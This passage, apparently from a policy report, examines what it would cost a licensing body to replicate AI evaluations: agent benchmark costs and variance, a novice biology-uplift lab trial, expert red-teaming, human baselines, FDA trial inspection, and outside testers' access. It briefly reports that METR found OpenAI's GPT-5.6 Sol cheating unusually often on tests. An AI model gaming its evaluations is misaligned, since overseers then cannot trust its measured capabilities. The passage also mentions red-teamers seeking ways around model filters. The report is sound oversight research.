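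Officials can separate the effect of the harness from other causes by re-running the test in the developer's harness before they try their own. If the re-run matches the developer's score but the independent rebuild doesn't, the new harness or tasks probably explain the difference. If the re-run doesn't match, officials should first check the model version, the settings and how the developer chose which result to report.

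### What repeated runs cost

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts, or about $1.84 each, at September 2025 token prices.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, estimates that doing eight runs would raise the bill for all nine models to about $320,000. At an average price, testing a single applicant's model on all nine benchmarks would cost about $4,400 for one run, or $36,000 for eight. Eight runs on each side are enough to detect a true gap of about 2.1 points at *s* = 1.5, and of about 7.6 points at *s* = 5.4.

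The article also collects prices for individual tests. Its figures for tests that train models or run other long computations are based on an assumed price of $1.50 or $2.50 an hour for a specialised chip, depending on the type. The table's last column shows the article's figures multiplied by eight.

| Test | What one run covers | Cost of one run | Cost of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 42 sets of language tasks, at 2022 prices | $85–$10,926 | $680–$87,400 |
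| TAU-bench Airline | Customer-service tasks for an airline | $0.31–$180 | $2.50–$1,440 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming problems | $4–$1,600 | $32–$12,800 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 | $40–$12,900 |
| GAIA | Questions that require web searches and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 | $62–$22,600 |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research tasks, computing only | $140–$840 | $1,120–$6,720 |
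| MLE-Bench | 75 data-science competitions | About $5,500 | About $44,000 |
| PaperBench | Reproduction of 20 research papers | About $9,500 | About $76,000 |

The ranges are wide because they cover different models and harnesses, and their upper ends are not true maximums. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

Grading an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. On PaperBench, running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model on 20 papers costs about $8,000, and grading the results with a small AI model adds $1,320. Grading them with o1 instead would cost about $16,600. A regulator that replaced a developer's cheap AI judge with a better one could therefore more than double the total cost.

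Some tests also have a minimum duration. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours for each competition, which adds up to 1,800 hours of chip time per run. Faster agent software doesn't shorten that allowance, but running the tasks in parallel reduces the wait. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of rented machines to finish in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks.

### Why the same test can cost 20 or 30 times more

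Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic in which the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report that one combination of harness and model cost $1,577 on Online Mind2Web and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. A higher reasoning setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons, so a licensing body cannot assume that the most expensive setting will produce a model's best score.

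Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka trace one large cost difference to caching. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and the hosting company charges much less for the part it has already processed and stored. On the same model and host, one attempt cost an average of $0.08 with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The host read 97% to 98% of pi's input from its cache, but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. With pi's share of cached input, Claude Code would have cost about $0.20. Claude Code's caching worked normally with two other models on the same host, so the failure was specific to that combination of agent, model and host. A licensing body that copied a developer's harness exactly but used a different host might pay a very different amount.

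The cost of an attempt depends heavily on the model. At list prices from 16 September 2026, among the most recent available, one attempt at the flight-delay job cost $0.45 to $0.83 with GLM-5.3 Flash and $8.61 to $10.67 with the larger GLM-5.3. These figures leave out cache discounts, which would lower them, and reasoning tokens, which would raise them. The researchers paid flat subscription fees instead. The job was also long, as the agent could run 40 experiments and typically read millions of tokens.

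A small benchmark with variable scores can cost more to repeat than a larger, more stable one. To detect a 3-point gap, officials would need four runs of a 500-task benchmark at *s* = 1.5, or 2,000 attempts. On a 95-task benchmark at *s* = 5.4, they would need 51 runs, or 4,845 attempts. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, the larger benchmark would cost about $3,700 and the smaller one about $8,900. If each attempt cost as much as the flight-delay job on GLM-5.3, the larger benchmark would cost about $17,000 to $21,000 and the smaller one about $42,000 to $52,000. The developer would also need to have made as many runs as the officials.

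Even identical attempts vary in cost. Three attempts by one agent cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. Across 25 pairings of agent and model, the most expensive of three attempts typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. These differences partly average out over hundreds of tasks, but a budget based on one trial attempt could still be badly wrong. Prices also change over time. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

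### Engineers and people who check the results

Few sources report how much labour the tests require. According to Kapoor and colleagues, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and the common software they built reduced this to hours. Building that software was a large engineering project, and they had to repair it along the way, for example when OpenAI removed an option from its API and several harnesses stopped working. A licensing body that re-runs each developer's test in the developer's harness would lose much of the benefit of a common system, because every new harness could need its own repairs.

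Checking the results also takes time. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' study, three experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 tasks, or nearly 11 minutes per task. At that rate, a full review of eight runs of a 95-task benchmark would take about 137 hours, roughly three and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. For tests that are cheap to run, the review could cost far more than the computing.

An AI model can do some of the work of reading transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues had one search 1,634 transcripts for particular kinds of failure, and people then checked a sample of what it found. This kind of search helped them discover that one harness for the customer-service benchmark included real test tasks among its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard them. Officials could avoid some of that waste by running a few tasks and reading the logs before ordering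 the rest.

Software can also save time by repeating only the tasks that failed, but this can distort the result. A second attempt is reasonable if a tool crashed because of a network fault. But if the agent itself failed, retrying those tasks while keeping all its successes can only raise the score. The rules for a re-run should specify which failures justify another attempt, and both teams should record every one.

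### Why shorter tests save less on agents

Testers can save a lot of money on static benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. The models differed mainly on a small share of the questions, so the rest added little to the ranking.

For agents, the best method in the article shortens the test by a factor of just 2 to 3.5. It keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. Each remaining task still needs a long attempt with many calls to the model, and its result still varies by chance. Results on these medium-difficulty tasks may also vary more from run to run than results on tasks that an agent always solves or always fails, so the shorter test may need more repeats. The article found no general way to shorten benchmarks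 that require the agent to train other models.

Even these savings are of limited use to a licensing body, because the methods are designed to preserve the models' ranking, while officials need to know whether one model's ability is above or below a fixed level. The invented example below uses a test with 20 easy, 30 medium and 50 hard tasks, and a danger threshold of 50%. The short version of the test contains only the medium tasks.

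| Model | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Full score | Short score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 0 | 32% | 40% |
| B | 20 | 18 | 2 | 40% | 60% |
| C | 20 | 18 | 20 | 58% | 60% |

Both versions rank B above A, but B crosses the threshold only in the short one. Officials could correct for this by raising the threshold for the short test. They then couldn't distinguish B from C, although C solves ten times as many hard tasks and is the only model above the threshold in the full test. New models are especially likely to cause this problem, because they may solve tasks that earlier models almost never did.

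Some shortened tests do estimate the full score. The tinyBenchmarks method uses 100 questions to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a set of 14,000 exam-style questions, with an error of about 2%. It relies on a statistical model of how answers to different questions are related, so its estimate could be less accurate for a new AI model with an unusual pattern of strengths.

A random sample of tasks is safer for a licensing body. If the developer has handed over its logs, officials can compare both sets of results on the same tasks, so they don't have to assume that the sample is exactly as difficult as the full test. The tolerance must be wider, however. With 100 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and one run each by the officials and the developer, it rises from 4.2 points to about 9.3. For a fifth of the price, officials could detect a misconfigured harness or a grossly inflated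 score, but would usually miss a true gap of 3 points.

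## Tests run by hand: the laboratory trial of AI help for novices

A licensing body that doubts an automated score can order more runs, often for a few thousand dollars. Tests that involve people are harder to repeat. For example, developers often claim that a model gives beginners little real help towards making a biological weapon. Software can mark the model's answers to biology questions, but testing whether those answers help beginners in a laboratory requires recruiting beginners to work in one.

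*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. It was a randomised controlled trial, so participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI help. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

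### How the trial worked

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The first group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the second group. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

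The participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Staff gave each participant goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

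The graders did not know who had used AI. Participants handed in their samples under secret codes, and two coordinators who did no grading mixed the samples from both groups. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began, and they wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group.

### What the trial found

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also gives the rates for the individual tasks.

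| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

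Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. A participant who fails an early step usually misses the later ones too, so the 22 comparisons are not independent and this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

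The results also depend on who is counted. The main analysis counted people who dropped out as failures, and the difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). A developer that wanted to show no effect would prefer the first analysis. The researchers had named it as their main one in advance, which is the best protection against choosing an analysis for its result.

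Tests on a screen give very different results from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered about 5% of biology questions correctly without AI and over 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, though the figure appears to compare odds rather than percentages. A licensing body could repeat a screen test far more cheaply than a laboratory trial, but it would be checking what beginners know rather than whether they can do the laboratory work, and someone who knows the right answer can still spoil the cells.

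### How many people a repeat would need

Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough. The tasks were much harder for beginners than the researchers expected, and so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

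The number of people needed per group depends on the two completion rates, *p*₁ without AI and *p*₂ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is roughly:

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group. This comes from 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436, where 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 used in the calculation for repeated agent runs.

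| Difference to detect | Without AI | With AI | People per group, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 70 |
| The forecast of experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 110 |
| A doubling of the observed rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| A tripling | 6.6% | 19.8% | 100 |
| A fivefold rise | 6.6% | 33.0% | 30 |
| The observed difference in growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 200 |

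Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. Using this test would reduce the 320 to about 250, which is still more than three times the size of their groups.

Repeating the trial with the same number of people would therefore be a weak check on its result. The AI group finished 1.4 percentage points behind, and chance alone could easily move that difference by about 10 points in either direction in a second trial. (This figure is rough because the formula works less well when successes are rare.) The AI group could finish 9 points ahead in the second trial, and the two results would still agree within the tolerance. A small trial could, however, detect a very large effect. About 30 participants per group would usually be enough to detect a fivefold effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill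 Uplift*, forecasters associated such a result in a future repeat with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The fewer people a developer recruits for a trial, the more likely it is to find "no significant difference", which may be the result it wants. A licensing body should therefore decide in advance how much help would be too much, and require the upper end of the estimated range to fall below that level. If the limit were twice the internet group's rate, Hong and colleagues' result would not pass, because their range for the core sequence extends to 2.62 times that rate.

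### Cost, staff and time

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI abilities. One of METR's researchers was a senior author of the study. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. The trial cost roughly 50 times as much as running all nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times for one model, which would cost about $36,000.

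METR argues that cost is not the main obstacle, because experts spent comparable sums building leading biology benchmarks (an estimated $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another). This comparison is useful for deciding which kind of test to create, but misleading for a body that repeats tests. An existing benchmark is cheap to run again, while a second trial needs new participants, supplies and months of laboratory time, although it would avoid some of the original spending, such as the cost of designing and piloting the tasks.

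A trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million if the whole cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, and about $4.9 million if only half of it did. Laboratory space is also limited. The researchers had aimed for 160 participants, so testing 640 in the same laboratory would take four rounds of that size, or 32 weeks.

METR considers skilled staff the bigger obstacle. Four people worked on the trial for over a year. They also relied on the independent statistician, safety officers and a three-person committee that decided who had attended enough sessions to count in the second analysis. An ethics board had to approve the protocol and every change to it, and a biosafety committee reviewed the laboratory work. Participants had to give informed consent, complete safety training and be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. A licensing body would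 have to arrange all this again with new participants, because the original ones are no longer beginners.

A new group of participants could produce a different result even with the same AI models. Among the internet-only participants, those who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully, so a repeat with stronger students might start from a higher baseline. People's skill with AI will also change. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although images can help to diagnose a failed experiment. More practised users might get more out of the models than these beginners did.

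### Models that change during the trial

Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to METR. The researchers gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. To repeat the trial exactly, a regulator would have to introduce the same models on the same days of the trial, and the developers would have to keep the old checkpoints available without their filters. Using current models instead would answer a more useful question but would no longer check the original result.

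METR notes that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The laboratory sessions alone took 39 working days, about twice the minimum of 20 that the EU's code of practice recommends for outside testers. METR therefore proposes separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the faster benchmark tests still predict what people can do. A licensing body could take part in such a trial instead of ordering one for every application.

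The proposal works only if a release is reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial. Published weights cannot be recalled, so for those models a licensing body would have to wait for a trial or decide without one.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists attack a model without a fixed script. A virologist might try to extract advice on a step that beginners usually get wrong, while a security researcher might look for a way around a filter. The result depends on the model and on the testers' knowledge, patience and luck. If a second team finds a weakness that the first missed, the developer may have been careless, or the second team may have been better.

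Suppose each competent tester has a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness in a week, independently of the others. A team of five will miss it 59% of the time, and a team of 20 will miss it 12% of the time. A developer with five testers could therefore honestly report that experts found nothing, and an official who hired five others would probably get the same result.

Successful attacks are much easier to check. The official can send the recorded prompts to the same checkpoint several times and ask another expert whether the replies are dangerous. To check a failed attack, the official would need new testers. The developer's original team could show whether its own result repeats, but it would start with the same ideas and blind spots.

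A licensing body could measure the testers as well as the model. It could give its own team and the developer's team an older model with known weaknesses and count how many of them each team finds in the same number of hours. If one team finds eight of ten and the other finds three, a report of "no serious problem found" means much less from the second team. Both teams should record their hours, qualifications, tools and failed attempts.

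Public data on what expert red-teamers earn is hard to find, so any budget for a second team is a guess. METR expects trials with experts to be harder to run than the one with beginners, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work that could be misused is harder to supervise.

### Human baselines

Some automated tests depend on earlier measurements of people. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, often 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, so METR had people attempt the tasks. The data came from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

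According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average but did not know the particular project. A "two-hour" task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less time.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of the tasks, questions METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. Participants could drop tasks on which they were stuck, and METR generally stopped any attempt that reached eight hours and averaged the times of only the successful ones. If a task usually takes people 12 hours, averaging only the few who finish within eight makes it look shorter than it is. A model that completes the task then looks less capable than it is.

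In METR's January 2026 update of its time-horizon test, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the other 26 relied on estimates. If a licensing body wanted three successful human attempts at each of those 26 tasks, and half of all attempts failed, it would need 156 attempts of at least eight hours each, or at least 1,248 hours of skilled work. At an assumed $100 an hour, pay alone would cost about $125,000, well above the price of most of the automated runs that depend on these times.

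The time a person takes to complete a task does not change when a developer releases a new model, so a licensing body could measure it once and use it for many applications. Checking these human baselines is therefore a better use of resources than repeating a trial with novices, as long as the tasks stay secret and hard enough to be useful.

### How medicines regulators check trials they cannot repeat

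Medicines regulators have faced this problem for decades. A large drug trial can involve thousands of patients, and no agency could afford to repeat one before every decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead reconstructs the analysis and inspects some of the trial sites.

According to *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, a company planning a US trial to support a new drug must submit the protocol, including the statistical methods, to the FDA before the first patient enrols. When the company later applies for approval, FDA reviewers often re-analyse the raw data using those methods.

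Re-analysing a trial's data can change the conclusion. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* gives the example of celecoxib, a painkiller. A prominent journal article used six-month results and reported less major bleeding with celecoxib than with similar drugs. Regulators analysed the one-year results, as the protocol had specified, and could not confirm the benefit.

Re-analysis cannot show whether the patients existed, so FDA also sends inspectors to hospitals and clinics. A computer tool ranks a trial's sites by 23 risk factors, including the number of patients, the results, serious side effects and complaints, and staff use the ranking to choose which sites to inspect, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A trial may have dozens or hundreds of sites,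 and FDA inspects two or three on average, according to *FDA's Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* (Alfaro, 2024), a training presentation by an FDA official. The law does not require any inspection before approval.

At the site, the inspector compares the submitted data with the original records, checks consent forms and looks for departures from the protocol. Alfaro describes a trial in which a doctor had to rate patients on ten scales before a three-hour infusion. Time stamps showed that some ratings were entered only after the infusion. The doctor claimed to have made them earlier and entered them from memory, and had also used a colleague's login for some patients. The FDA did not reject the trial. Its inspection office recommended a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under different assumptions, such as leaving out the doubtful data, to see whether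 the conclusion still holds.

FDA rarely classes a site's problems as serious. In FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, only 15 of 609 inspections of clinical investigators (2.5%) were classified as calling for official action. This could mean that most trials are sound or that the classification is lenient. Some inspectors told GAO they were frustrated that the problems they found did not lead to more serious classifications. FDA also lacks staff. Between 2018 and mid-2023, it was late in completing about 30% of inspections of one common type, and a new inspector can need up to a year before working alone.

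### A fraud that an inspection caught

The case of the antibiotic Ketek shows the value of inspecting a trial site in person. Its manufacturer, Aventis, ran a large safety trial, Study 3014, in 2001 and 2002. The doctor who enrolled the most patients submitted records for 407. An FDA inspector visited her in October 2002 and suspected that some patients and data were invented. Criminal investigators then gathered evidence that more than 200 of the 407 had not taken part and that one did not exist, according to FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceedings and Opportunity to Explain (NIDPOE)* (2006). The doctor pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

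Recomputing the results from the submitted records would have counted the invented patients as real, though a careful analyst might still have become suspicious. In *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), a hearing record from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, the subcommittee's chairman lists the warning signs: the first 300 patients had no side effects, every patient took the medicine exactly as instructed, and many enrolled within minutes of each other while the office was closed for lunch.

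The chairman said that Aventis, its contractor and the ethics board had known of misconduct at the site before the FDA inspection, but none had told the agency. Prosecutors declined to charge Aventis. If his account is right, only a public inspector's routine visit exposed the fraud, even though three private bodies were supervising the trial.

FDA handled the discovery less well. It did not tell its own advisory committee about the data problems, and it later approved the drug. According to the Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*, officials said they had kept silent to protect the investigation and had used the study only to look for evidence against the drug, not to support approval. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes an internal memo from March 2004 in which FDA staff found "multiple instances of fraud" and could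 not vouch for the data from any site. A licensing body should decide in advance who must be told about a failed check and what happens to the application in the meantime.

Inspectors can also arrive too late or see false records. FDA scrutinised 16 sites in RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, and data from eight of them were unusable because of misconduct and other serious problems, according to Slate (2015). FDA does not choose sites at random, so this does not show that half of all the trial's sites were bad. In a trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, a manager and a contractor's employee in Shanghai altered the original records to hide violations, The Hospitalist reports. An inspector who compared the submitted data with those records might have found a perfect match. FDA learned of the cover-up from one of the drug's developers.

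### What a licensing body could borrow

Advance registration would be the easiest part to copy. Before each human trial, including any it later abandoned, a developer would file a plan naming the main measure, the number of participants and the analysis. Reasonable plans can still change, so a licensing body could require developers to report each change with its date and the reason. After their trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production by a factor of five, because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They did this before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

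The regulator would also need a right to the participant-level data, because voluntary sharing works badly. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022) reports that researchers who tried to re-analyse 62 trials behind approved medicines obtained the data for only ten. For a trial of AI help, the data would include each person's group, attendance, results and conversations with the model. The consent form would have to allow the developer to pass these on.

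An observer would replace the site inspection. FDA chooses among many sites, but a trial like Active Site's has only one, so officials would choose which sessions to attend. The 2025 trial ran for 39 days with two sessions a day. One person could attend all 78 in 312 hours, a small expense beside $1.9 million. If something improper happened in one session out of ten, an official who attended eight at random, without notice, would have about a 60% chance of being present for at least one of those. The observer could check that the firewall works, that staff do not coach anyone and that both groups have the same supplies. These things are hard to establish afterwards from the records. In the 2025 trial, for example, four people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI, and the researchers had to take their word for how much. Excluding the four did not change the conclusions.

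In blind re-grading, a second grader marks some of the same work without knowing the participant's group or the first grade. Laboratory samples would need secure storage, and some would spoil, but graders could reread instrument files and DNA sequences at any time. The method is even simpler for written answers or red-teaming transcripts.

Re-grading a random sample is not enough when success is rare. In the 2025 trial, 144 people did not complete the core sequence. If an official re-graded 50 of them at random and found no mistakes, as many as six of the other 94 could still have been wrongly marked as failures. That is a large number when the whole trial recorded only nine successes. The official should re-grade all nine successes and everyone who came close, plus a random sample of the rest.

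## Outside testers of frontier models: access, time and test awareness

Independent testers already examine some of the most advanced AI models (frontier models) before release. Some work for government institutes and others for private research groups, and most depend on the developer's cooperation. They usually run their own tests instead of repeating the developer's, but a licensing body would need much of the same access and would have the same difficulty interpreting its results.

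### What developers have let outsiders test

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared how eight developers treated outside testers, drawing partly on the companies' own answers to a survey. The comparison has no details for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. It also does not give the length of testers' access at Anthropic, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts at a week or less.

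| Developer and model | Longest access before release | What outsiders tested | Who could publish the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Early versions | Testers, after the company's review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Early and final versions, including one without safety training | Testers, after the company's review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | A preview version with safety filters off | Google DeepMind wrote the reports |
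| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | A version without safety training | Testers, after the company's review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | A version without safety training | Testers, without approval once the model was out |

The longest period in the table, xAI's more than five weeks, is the hardest to check. It would be over 25 business days, but Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20, the minimum that the EU's code of practice recommends for most tests. The researchers relied on public documents and xAI did not name its testers, so both the researchers and xAI could be reporting honestly.

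A week is enough for only the simplest tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, and quality checks and a report bring the total to one to two weeks. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two improving prompts, trying new attacks and reading examples closely. Full expert red-teaming or a study with human participants can take several more weeks. To save time, AISI designed its tests and drafted the format of its report before it received the model.

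At the time, AISI thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe. A licence need not certify safety, but the public might think it does.

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, the research non-profit, more access and information for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The guide is especially useful for replication, because outsiders otherwise have to guess how the developer got its best scores.

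### Who can change the report

METR could not publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. The same condition applied when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards (the documents that developers publish about new models) include from outside reports. Google DeepMind's outside testers gave the company their data and analyses, and its own experts then rated how serious the problems were.

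OpenAI allowed METR to report that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated unusually often, so requiring a company's approval does not always block unfavorable findings. But readers cannot tell what a company has removed. A licensing body could let developers delete trade secrets and dangerous details but keep sole control of the score and the conclusion itself.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and the company's staff tried to reproduce them on both the early and final versions of the model. This is an easy way to check whether a problem remained in the released model. It cannot show whether Anthropic's own results were right, because nobody outside the company repeated those.

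### Access to the model and access to the test

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before. They argue that the first level is the minimum that the EU code requires.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and replies, written reasoning, a version without safety training | Brief statements about the results | At least 20 business days |
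| 2 | Further training on the testers' own data; the probability of each token in a reply | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | The model's internal activity | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access can greatly reduce the work some measurements take. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies. A tester who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the tester can see token probabilities, multiplying the probabilities of each token in the answer gives the answer's probability directly, though only for that exact wording. A tester who can train the model further can see what it might do for someone who stole its weights and trained it to help with attacks.

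For replication, the information a developer supplies (the table's third column) matters more than the level of access to the model (the second). An official can re-run most automated tests by sending prompts and reading replies, but also needs the tasks, the harness and the original transcripts, and even a detailed description of the methods may leave some of these out. At the first level of information, a developer might supply only a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A licensing body could not check a statement like this, so it would want the third level of information even for a test that needed only the first level of access.

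### What developers promise about replication

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks from their models. The 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored these documents on 65 criteria, including "replication of evaluations by third parties". On that criterion, Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI and Amazon 25%, and Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI 10%. G42, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 0%. Even at the highest-scoring companies, management could decide whether to involve outsiders.

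These low scores, if anything, overstate replication. A company could earn full marks by having outsiders, rather than its own staff, measure a model's dangerous capabilities, so no test would be repeated. However, the scores cover written promises, not what companies do. xAI scored 10%, but it says it gave testers more than five weeks with Grok 4.

None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Vague wording matters more now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, because a promise to involve outsiders "as appropriate" is hard to enforce.

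### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how a change of checkpoint can complicate a comparison. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before.

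Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so the success rate had apparently doubled within weeks.

Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint, with six successes, was better at this task than the earlier one, with three. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes could fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 equally likely ways. In 62,120 of these, one checkpoint would have three or fewer successes, so the probability is about 0.37. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes to bring it below the usual threshold of 0.05.

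By the formula used earlier for the laboratory trial, a tester would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 30% and 60%. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 40 attempts could use 4 billion tokens, which would take more than four and a half days at 10,000 tokens a second.

The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, chance would produce a difference this large about 21% of the time. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. That is plausible, and both results suggest that the newer checkpoint was stronger, but neither is conclusive alone. Counting completed steps might reveal a difference between the checkpoints in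 fewer attempts, because an attack that fails at step 30 would then count for more than one that fails at step 5.

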